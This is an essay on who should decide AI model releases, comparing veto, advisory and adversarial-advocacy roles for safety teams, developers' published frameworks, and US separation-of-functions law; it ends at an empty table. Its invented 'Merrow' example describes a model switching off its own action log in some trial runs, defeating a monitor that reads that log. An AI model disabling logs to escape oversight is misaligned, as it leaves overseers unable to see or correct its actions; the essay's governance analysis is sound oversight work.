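# Veto, advice or adversarial advocacy: what role should safety teams at AI developers have?

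## The release decision and three roles for a safety team

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams to find out what a new model could do wrong, or help its users do wrong, before the company deploys it. People disagree about how much power these teams should have over the release decision. A team with a veto can stop a release without having to persuade the people who want it. A team with an advisory role gives a balanced recommendation that someone else may reject. A team that practises adversarial advocacy builds the strongest honest case against release and argues it before a decision-maker who belongs to neither side. The choice of role affects how often a company makes the wrong decision and how easily the people under review can gain control over their reviewers.

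Such decisions can hold back a company's most important product. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest risk level in its own rules. Someone had to judge that this uncertainty justified a delay.

### From tests to decision

A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, delay it or stop work on it. Deployment includes use inside the company, where a model may write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. Four steps usually come before this decision.

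Testers begin by measuring what the model can do. Letting a model try to help build a biological weapon would be unsafe, so testers give it harmless proxy tasks that require similar knowledge. Success on these tasks is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability, because answering questions about a weapon is easier than making one. Better prompts or further training might also draw out an ability that the tests missed, so failure doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

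A team then writes up the risk. It may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer describe the system and its setting, list the unacceptable outcomes, and argue that each is improbable enough. The work can be slow. Anthropic's 60-page report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). Anthropic released the model in May and published the report that autumn, so this first attempt came too late to inform the release decision.

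Next, someone who did not write the document looks for flaws in it. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the head of Anthropic's stress-testing team called this job a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. For the Opus 4 report, that team checked the facts and wrote a critique that disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

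Finally, the decider settles the matter, and is not always the person who signs. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that if a board can reverse executives' decisions, then in theory the board is the decider. In practice, the board decides only if it hears of the dispute in time and feels free to act.

The release decision also depends on many smaller ones. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues note in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a release follows perhaps hundreds of earlier decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A safety team that gets involved only at the end may have little left to decide.

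### The three roles

| | Veto | Advisory role | Adversarial advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word? | The safety team, when it says no | The decider | A decider who belongs to neither side |
| What must the team argue? | Nothing; it judges whether the risk is acceptable | Both sides, ending in a recommendation | The strongest honest case against release |
| What follows if it objects? | The release stops | The decider weighs the objection and may go ahead | Both sides argue and the decider rules |

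The holder of a veto can stop a release but cannot order one. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the poll before a rocket launch, when a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket and nobody has to win an argument. Advice to stop, by contrast, has no more force than advice to proceed. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's structure treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike, and wanted a risky step to require approval from the testing team, the advisory group, the executives and the board. The blog post *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations* recommended a narrower change, a veto for the heads of the testing team and the advisory group. One reply is that a veto changes who gets the job. A company may fill a powerful post with someone less cautious or less independent than the person it would have accepted as an adviser, and a sharp critic who has to persuade people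 could be more useful than a veto-holder who fails to notice problems.

An adviser has to weigh the case for release as well as the case against it. The adviser's instructions determine how much weight to give the company's convenience. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The adviser therefore does some of the balancing before the decision-maker sees the recommendations.

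Clymer and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial advocacy in which evaluators read each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is not safe enough. They recommended this because safety cases have a known tendency to omit important threats without evaluators noticing. They wanted several rounds of reply, some in person, and at least as much expert effort on the risk case as on the safety case. But they assigned the risk case to outside experts. An in-house team would lack those experts' independence, and its budget would determine whether it could match the effort put into the safety case.

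Companies can also mix the roles. A safety team might advise on most releases and hold a veto only under listed conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a list for an outside supervisor, covering training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and autonomous agents working outside an isolated test environment. They warn that a company can draft the list so that it never applies. An advocate who loses before the chief executive might be allowed to appeal to the board. Internal auditors already have a similar channel. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains that they work for the company but report to the board's audit committee.

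Much then depends on the rules for an override, in which a higher body or executive goes against the safety team's recommendation or veto. A veto that the chief executive can override the same afternoon is little more than advice, except that the override may leave a record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want that record to name the person responsible. Requiring a team to argue against release while also giving it the power to forbid release looks awkward, because the team would be judging its own argument.

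### Two ways to be wrong

A false approval releases a model whose risk is unacceptable, and a false block stops or delays one whose risk is acceptable. Both definitions depend on the risk at the time of the decision, not on what happens afterwards. Suppose a company will tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, a figure Clymer and colleagues use as an example, and releases a model that carries a one-in-twenty chance. That is a false approval, even though nineteen times out of twenty no catastrophe follows and the decision looks sound.

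False blocks are even harder to detect, because nobody can observe how a model would have behaved if it had been released. They still do harm, since customers go without a useful product, the company loses income, and colleagues may stop taking the safety team seriously. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but never for delays has reason to block too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

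Safe and unsafe models can produce similar test results, so wherever a company sets the bar, some unsafe models will clear it and some safe ones will not. Raising the bar reduces false approvals but adds false blocks. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has made this kind of choice by treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The delay to Astra followed the same logic.

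Giving one more person a veto also makes release harder, provided that person sometimes says no when the others say yes. To reduce both errors at once, a company needs better evidence or a better use of the evidence it has. Advocacy is attractive mainly because an opponent may find a fact that the safety case left out. But a one-sided case may alarm a decider into blocking a safe model, or a decider who hears the same team oppose every release may learn to discount the team's arguments.

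### Capture and its four channels

A reviewer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. Most writing on capture concerns government regulators. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before 2008, and argued that money and jobs only partly explained it. A safety team sits closer to the people it reviews than most regulators do, and those people can influence it in at least four ways. An invented AI developer, Merrow, will serve as the example. It has a product team that builds and sells models, a safety team that reviews them, a chief executive and a board committee.

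*Pay and promotion.* Merrow's head of safety hopes to run a product group, and the executives who make those appointments are waiting for a launch. Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, tested this kind of pressure on 74 internal auditors. Those who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with managers on aggressive accounting. Giving the board's audit committee more power made the auditors even less objective, so a stronger board may not protect safety reviewers.

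*Dismissal or reorganisation.* After a harsh review, Merrow's chief executive moves the safety team's biologists into the product team. Nobody loses a job, but the biologists now report to the manager whose models they test. Outsiders can rarely tell a move like this from a routine reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Another TNW article lists three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026. Staff who have seen colleagues' teams close may become more cautious, whatever the motive was.

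*Dependence for information.* Merrow's safety team has to ask the engineers which monitors are running and who reads the alerts. The engineers answer a friendly reviewer within the hour but make a hostile one wait until the next week. Bowman's account suggests this could give the engineers a lot of leverage, because most of the last months of work on the Opus 4 report went into gathering such facts. Supplying too much information can also give leverage. Kwak cites research on interest groups that get their way by flooding regulators with complex material.

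*Shared outlook.* Merrow's safety and product staff studied in the same departments, go to the same parties and agree that a rival would behave worse. Kwak distinguishes three mechanisms: people more readily adopt the views of those they see as their own group, those of higher status and those in their social circle. He recounts that when a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's regulator.

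Capture is hard to prove because reviewers who give way can nearly always cite a respectable reason. And as Kwak points out, a bad outcome does not show that their decision was bad when they made it.

### One release under three designs

Merrow's new model carries out office work on its own. In 4 of 600 trial runs, it switched off the log of its actions. The product team blames a faulty test environment and says a monitor will catch any repeat. The safety team suspects the behaviour is real and wants six weeks to find out, but the launch is ten days away.

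Under a veto, the head of safety can stop the launch. If the test environment was at fault and the model was safe, Merrow loses six weeks unnecessarily. The veto can also fail without leaving any record of a dispute. Suppose the head of safety has used it twice this year and fears that the chief executive will ask the board to abolish it if she uses it again. She then approves the launch on condition that the monitor runs.

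In an advisory role, the safety team sends the chief executive a memo. The team estimates a 60 per cent chance that the behaviour is real, describes what customers would gain from the model, and recommends either a six-week delay or a trial with fifty customers. The chief executive has promised investors a launch this quarter. He focuses on the 40 per cent chance that the behaviour is not real and launches on time. If the risk was unacceptable, this is a false approval, made despite an honest written warning. A team that expected to be overruled might have recommended only the trial, to keep its influence for the next dispute.

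Under adversarial advocacy, the board committee must decide, because the chief executive has already promised the launch. The product team presents a safety case and the safety team presents a risk case. The safety team argues that, at half a million sessions a week, the trial rate would mean more than three thousand sessions a week without a log. It must also disclose that the test environment crashed twice that month, since its duty is to make an honest case. Under questioning, the product team concedes that the monitor reads the same log that the model switched off. A careful adviser could have found this flaw too, but adversarial advocacy gives somebody the job of looking for it. The design still needs directors with the time and knowledge to follow the argument. If they approve the launch anyway, the safety team can do nothing more unless the rules let it appeal to the full board.

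### What kinds of evidence exist

No one has run this comparison at a real company. AI developers do not assign veto powers at random, they make few major releases, and they keep most of their internal arguments private. Even with full access, a researcher could seldom tell whether a blocked model would have been harmful, or whether a released model was safe or just happened not to cause harm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves to future research how safety teams, auditors, outside evaluators and boards should divide the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as unsettled whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

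The available evidence is indirect. Developers' published rules show who holds a power on paper, but not whether anyone uses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gave Amazon 10 per cent for having people who can "advise and challenge management", based on the company's published framework. Administrative law offers long experience of separating prosecutors from judges, but in government agencies rather than companies. Formal models derive error rates from assumptions about what people know and want. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of the governance theories behind their proposals establishes that the proposals will work. Experiments can assign roles at random, but usually to volunteers with little at stake. Field studies follow real reviewers in banks, audit firms and public agencies, where mistakes tend to come to light sooner than they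 might with AI. Accident reports describe in detail the safety offices that failed, but contain little about those that prevented an accident. The record at AI developers is the most relevant evidence, but it is short, and much of it comes from people who had quarrelled with the company or were defending it.

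## Who decides under AI developers' own rules

Six large AI developers have published rules for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Under most of these rules, safety staff advise and executives decide, though in some cases a board committee above the executives can stop a release. None of the written rules assigns anyone to argue against release before a neutral decision-maker.

### OpenAI

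OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, does most of the formal reviewing. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it receives a report on what a model can do and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and suggest changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

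This role is advisory. OpenAI's framework allows executives to decide without the group's recommendation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by never finishing its review. Executives also appoint the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that executives may renew, so those who want to stay have a reason to avoid displeasing the executives they advise.

The group has more power over some earlier questions. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. A model outside the framework doesn't need a recommendation. If a model reaches the "critical" level, the rules also require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But someone still has to conclude that the model has reached that level, and executives make the final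 decision on every recommendation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI made it an independent committee in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and together with the full board it could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. Seven months later, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that the committee could review decisions and demand reports, while the board could reverse a decision. Neither text made clear whether the committee could stop a release alone.

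When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the change. Delaware's terms allow the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not its shareholders' returns.

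The committee therefore holds a veto, but the safety team does not. The committee's members are outside directors who learn about a model through briefings and contact with staff. The Preparedness Framework does not expressly give the advisory group a right to appeal to them when its advice is rejected.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, and kept the decision procedure of the Preparedness Framework. It added a second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, to oversee severe risks for EU purposes, but does not specify whether they could stop a European release on their own. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI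 must now document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A critic would be well placed to describe those conditions, but OpenAI does not require that a critic do so.

### Anthropic

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and the company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and the feedback, and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate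 and on any plans for deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose a majority of the board.

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than any safety adviser at OpenAI. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, and if the officer and the chief executive must agree, the officer can veto a deployment the chief executive wants. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree, or who can remove the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A founder may find it easier than a junior employee to refuse a chief executive, but he also has a stake in the company's success and probably shares much of its outlook.

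The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk analysis, which compares a company's models with everyone else's, "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic might concede, for example, that a model could help someone build a weapon, yet argue that releasing it adds little danger because rivals already sell similar models. In a crowded market that argument could justify almost any release, so there is good reason to require more people's approval. The requirement's weak point is that one of the two people it restrains may decide whether it applies, because Anthropic leaves judgement calls about the policy's meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on an earlier version from February 2026, suggested that the board should approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability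 level. That rule would be harder to argue around, though someone would still have to measure the capability.

Risk Reports also aren't tied to releases, so a new model can reach customers between two reports. If it is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of its risks, and the officer must still approve the deployment. But the steps for collecting feedback and informing the board are part of the Risk Report process. For some models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next report reviews how the company made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

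Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that this implied a pause whenever the company could not meet the standard, although it could lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Such a commitment works like a veto that no particular person holds. But people who want to avoid a pause have a reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous enough to require one, and Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for the change. The current policy requires delay only in listed situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

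The internal feedback step is the part of Anthropic's procedure that most resembles adversarial advocacy. Staff look for weaknesses, and their comments reach the directors as well as the executives. Yet Anthropic names no team to write the comments and requires nobody to argue against release. The Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the Opus 4 sabotage report. When Evan Hubinger announced that team in January 2024, he described its job as attacking Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations, and showing by experiment how they could fail. A team with this job can find many weaknesses in an argument and still accept its conclusion, as this one did with Opus 4. Its critique also goes first to the people who run the company. Anthropic may use the feedback to revise the report, which should improve it but could also make the remaining weaknesses harder for directors to see. Directors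 can check this only if they read the feedback too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also contains a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model.

External review comes later, and Anthropic has to commission it only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Under a change that Anthropic (2026) logged in April, the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. It had not requested one by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board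 and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Ordinarily the two deciders have already approved the report by then, so a bad review can embarrass the company or change its next decision but does not hold up the current one.

The first condition has already proved hard to apply. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Because the duty to commission a review depends on a particular model, a literal reading would let Anthropic meet the threshold as a company without triggering the duty.

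Anthropic has gone beyond its written policy. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access like an employee's and publish its risk assessments. An evaluator with such access depends less on the product team for facts. Under earlier, tighter terms, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review, although it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to provide for evaluators inside every frontier developer, which is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

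### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. In April 2025 it described two senior councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, and the Responsibility and Safety Council has the chief operating officer as one of its co-chairs. A body that can reject a safety case has a veto, but if its leaders also run the company, they are reviewing their own decisions.

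Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates receive a recommendation for deployment, in which staff argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives decide, and they must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. The framework doesn't require anyone to write a case against deployment.

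Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, is looser. Research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed, and a leadership team asks for more tests, demands more safeguards or approves the release. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes no separate step for approving a release. Risk owners would find it awkward to argue against a release, because they would have to say that their own efforts to reduce the risk had failed.

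### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets companies choose who makes safety decisions. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the procedure. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises to consult an advisory group has to do so. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and the company must report on these concerns to its officers and directors every quarter.

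The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, assigns responsibilities in more detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, the executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks from their work. A board committee or another independent body oversees them, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether risk management as a whole works. Another executive, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors risk management. Signatories must also encourage unbiased risk assessment by setting incentives and giving risk staff enough independence.

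These duties address two channels of capture, career incentives and reorganisation under a product manager, more directly than SB 53 does, but they do not give the monitoring executive a veto or a duty to oppose anything. In its public account of how it meets the Code, OpenAI assigns European oversight to its Irish board but names no executive for the monitoring role.

### Proposals for an explicit opponent

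In AI, the idea of a formal opponent goes back to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. None of the six companies requires a formal opponent, and a company that did would also need someone neutral to decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could plausibly fill that role, since its members are outside directors with the power to halt a release. Anthropic could use its board and the Trust if it asked them to rule before a launch, instead of only sending them the papers afterwards.

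Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), offer a way to record objections inside the company. In Assurance 2.0, the method they use for building safety cases, a challenger writes down each doubt as a "defeater", a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks because it failed a set of hacking tests. A challenger might object that the model was tested without a tool that real attackers have. The developer must then answer with evidence, weaken the claim or leave the doubt on the record. When Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a safety case about cyberattacks, they found it hard to quantify confidence in the conclusion. They suggested ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and how to explain the remaining doubt to executives.

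An objection in this form is harder to lose than a comment on a draft, and later readers can see how the developer dealt with it. However, the challenger is working through someone else's argument. If the developer never considered a threat, the argument may have no step where an objection about it naturally fits. People writing a risk case start from what could go wrong, so they have more freedom to raise such a threat.

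In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett proposes internal auditors with a direct line to the board, who would examine whether the company's risk management works. This would improve directors' general knowledge of the company. The auditors might discover that evaluators had too little time, or that a safeguard described in a safety case was not running. Staff could also bring concerns to them. Schuett accepts that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice. If the auditors also had to argue the risk case, they could hardly assess a release procedure impartially, because they would have taken one side in it.

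### The arrangements compared

The entries for the last four companies follow the 2025 versions of their rules.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Is anyone assigned to argue against release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No |
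| Anthropic | Staff experts draft the Risk Report; other staff comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named, beyond the board's general authority over the company | No, though internal feedback must look for weaknesses |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | No |
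| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the deployment recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | No |
| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | No |
| xAI | Not specified; risk owners manage each area | Not specified | Not specified | No |

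## How administrative law separates prosecutors from judges, and whether it changes outcomes

Since 1946, American federal agencies have had to follow a rule that lawyers call separation of functions. The people who investigate or prosecute a case may not decide it or privately advise those who do. The six AI developers' rules lack this division between arguing and deciding.

The rule addresses a problem that Congress created by giving some agencies all three jobs. The standard example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its commissioners vote to accuse a company when they have "reason to believe" that it has broken the law. A commission lawyer then presents the case to an administrative law judge, who also works for the commission. On appeal, the commissioners decide whether their own accusation was right. Ohlhausen, who was a commissioner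 at the time, notes in *Administrative Litigation at the FTC* (2016) that the commissioners need not defer to the judge on the facts or the law.

### The compromise of 1946

In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress separated prosecuting staff from judging staff inside each agency rather than moving all the judging to separate bodies. This separation, in section 554(d) of title 5 of the US Code, applies to cases that an agency must decide on a formal record after a hearing.

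The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from taking part in the decision or advising on it, in that case or any other with related facts. They may still appear "as witness or counsel in public proceedings". A prosecutor can therefore argue as hard as she likes at the hearing, where the other side can answer, but she cannot privately tell the commissioners afterwards what she thinks of a witness.

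Other rules protect the judge. The official code on govinfo forbids the person who hears the evidence to consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. It also bars that person from working under investigators or prosecutors. In 1976 Congress banned anyone outside the agency with an interest in a case from privately discussing its merits with the people deciding it, including commissioners. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record.

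Courts have read the ban on accusers acting as judges broadly. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist), an appeals court considered a judge who had advised an FTC commissioner while the agency was investigating the same encyclopaedia company. The court reasoned that Congress wanted to bar anyone who had picked up private information about a case, or developed a will to win it, from judging it, whatever their job title.

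The Act has three large exceptions. Separation does not apply to applications for initial licences, such as a first permit to run a power plant. According to the licensing provisions on govinfo, one of the agency's "responsible employees" may recommend the decision on such an application, and that employee may have spent months examining it. Separation also does not apply to disputes about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers such as railways. Finally, it does not apply to the heads of the agency, who may approve an accusation and later judge it even though their staff may not. *Separation of Functions* (1984), an article about the federal energy regulator, describes the Act as restricting adversarial employees below the level of agency heads.

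### Why the law keeps them apart

Much of the reasoning comes from the 1941 report of a committee that the Attorney General set up to study federal agencies. The committee thought that someone who had immersed himself in one side of a case could no longer judge it dispassionately. It also thought that investigators who helped decide a case would bring in facts they had learned privately, which the other side had never had a chance to challenge. The majority nonetheless opposed splitting every agency in two, because it feared that separate prosecuting and judging bodies would pursue conflicting policies. It thought that dividing the staff within each agency would remove most of the danger, though a minority wanted more separation.

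The Supreme Court drew on this history in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). Immigration inspectors investigated some cases and presided over deportation hearings in others, so two inspectors could judge each other's investigations. The presiding inspector also had to question witnesses on the government's behalf. The Court ruled that these hearings violated the Act, and Congress exempted deportation hearings from it later that year.

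The Constitution requires less separation than the Act does. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board that had investigated a doctor to also decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court presumed that the board's members were honest, and required anyone who objected to show that the particular arrangement carried too great a risk of bias.

The US Supreme Court set a limit on that tolerance in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). Ronald Castille, as district attorney of Philadelphia, had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as the state's chief justice, he took part in a ruling that reinstated Williams's death sentence. The Court held that he should have stood aside, because a judge who made a critical decision as a prosecutor may be unable to look at it afresh. The holding did not depend on whether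 his vote had changed the result.

Commissioners who approve charges and then judge them are in a rather similar position, yet the Act permits it. Michael Asimow's 1981 study of federal agencies, *When the Curtain Falls*, paid more attention to their staff. He argued that people who had argued for one side should stay out of the decision, but that deciders still needed private help from specialists who had not taken sides. Asimow (2023) examined whether approving a charge makes agency heads prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

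### Who can dismiss the judge

Separating prosecutors from judges does little good if someone else can put pressure on both. Recent Supreme Court rulings have substantially changed the position of agency judges and commissioners, though not because the Court found them biased. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seeks civil penalties for fraud, the accused have a right to a jury. A lower court had also ruled that Congress gave the SEC's in-house judges too much protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court did not decide that question.

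In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that FTC commissioners could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump had fired two of them because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court classed the FTC's in-house judging, rule-making and lawsuits as executive power, but did not decide whether the same applies to judges in bodies such as the Tax Court. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to other commissions that sue, make binding rules and judge claims.

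The majority argued that putting one elected person in control of the agency makes it accountable, because voters know whom to blame. People make a similar argument for leaving release decisions to a chief executive. That arrangement has a similar drawback, since a decision-maker whom the chief executive can dismiss will find it hard to rule against a launch the chief executive wants.

### A release is more like a first licence

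The analogy with prosecution has a weakness, because a release decision is more like an application for an initial licence, which the Act exempts from separation, than like an accusation. When Merrow, the invented developer, wants to launch its office model, nobody alleges that the product team has broken the law. The argument is mostly about technical forecasts, such as how often the model will switch off its log and whether a monitor will detect it. Congress exempted initial licences on roughly these grounds. It saw them as closer to making policy than to judging guilt, and wanted the people deciding to be able to consult their specialists freely.

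The exemption does not cover taking away a licence. Shulman's *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* therefore treats accusatory and non-accusatory licensing cases separately. If Merrow's safety team wanted to withdraw a model already in use because the product team had hidden a test result, the dispute would be much more like a prosecution.

The stakes differ too. A defendant before an agency may lose money or a livelihood, and Wong Yang Sung faced deportation, whereas Merrow's product team stands to lose six weeks. The people most at risk are members of the public, who take no part in the decision. The burden of proof should therefore be different. In a prosecution the accuser carries it, and the defendant goes free if the evidence is insufficient, while an applicant for a licence has to make the case for getting one. The licensing rule suits a release better, because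 the prosecution rule would favour the launch when the evidence was evenly balanced.

The right to a jury therefore has no bearing on a release, and neither does most of the constitutional law on fair trials. The worry that people become committed to their side still applies, because it concerns how people think rather than what the accused might lose. A safety team that has spent a month on a risk case will want to win, as will a product team that has spent a year on the model and a chief executive who has promised investors a launch. If a developer copied the American rules, the exception for agency heads would still let that chief executive decide. A developer that wanted the benefits of separation would have to drop the exception, since it covers the person most likely to have made up his mind.

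A company could also adopt the rule against private influence with little effort. Merrow's head of product might have lunch with the directors, while the head of safety gets half an hour on the agenda. Once a review opened, the company could bar both from discussing its merits privately with the directors, and require a written note of any such conversation that happened anyway. The 1976 ban on outside contacts also applies to formal licence hearings, so the applicant may not lobby the deciders in private even in cases that Congress exempted from separation.

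The main drawback of separation is lost expertise. If everyone who understands the model has taken a side, the directors have no neutral expert to ask what a test result means. One possible remedy, based on Asimow's distinction, is to keep a few specialists out of the dispute so they can advise the directors, though a small developer might not have enough specialists to do this.

### What happened when the labour board split

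The National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints about unfair practices by employers and unions, has changed its structure twice, so we can look for an effect on its decisions. Until October 1942, the board approved every complaint before judging it. After that, its regional directors could issue complaints without the board's approval unless the case raised a new question. In 1947 Congress gave the job of issuing complaints to a General Counsel, whom the President appoints. Rosenblum, in *A New Look at the General Counsel's Unreviewable Discretion*, explains that the General Counsel has "final authority" over whether to issue a complaint, so the board can no longer start a case that the General Counsel declines.

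Posner's *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1972) used these changes to test a claim by Philip Elman, a former FTC commissioner. Elman believed agencies dislike dismissing cases they have brought, because a dismissal makes the members look inept, snubs their staff and encourages others to break the law. If Elman was right, the board should have dismissed more cases once it stopped bringing them. Posner sampled more than 1,100 decisions by the board and the FTC. The table shows his results for the board, excluding dismissals that were not a real defeat for the agency.

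| Period | Who issued complaints | Contested cases | Dismissed completely | Dismissed at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
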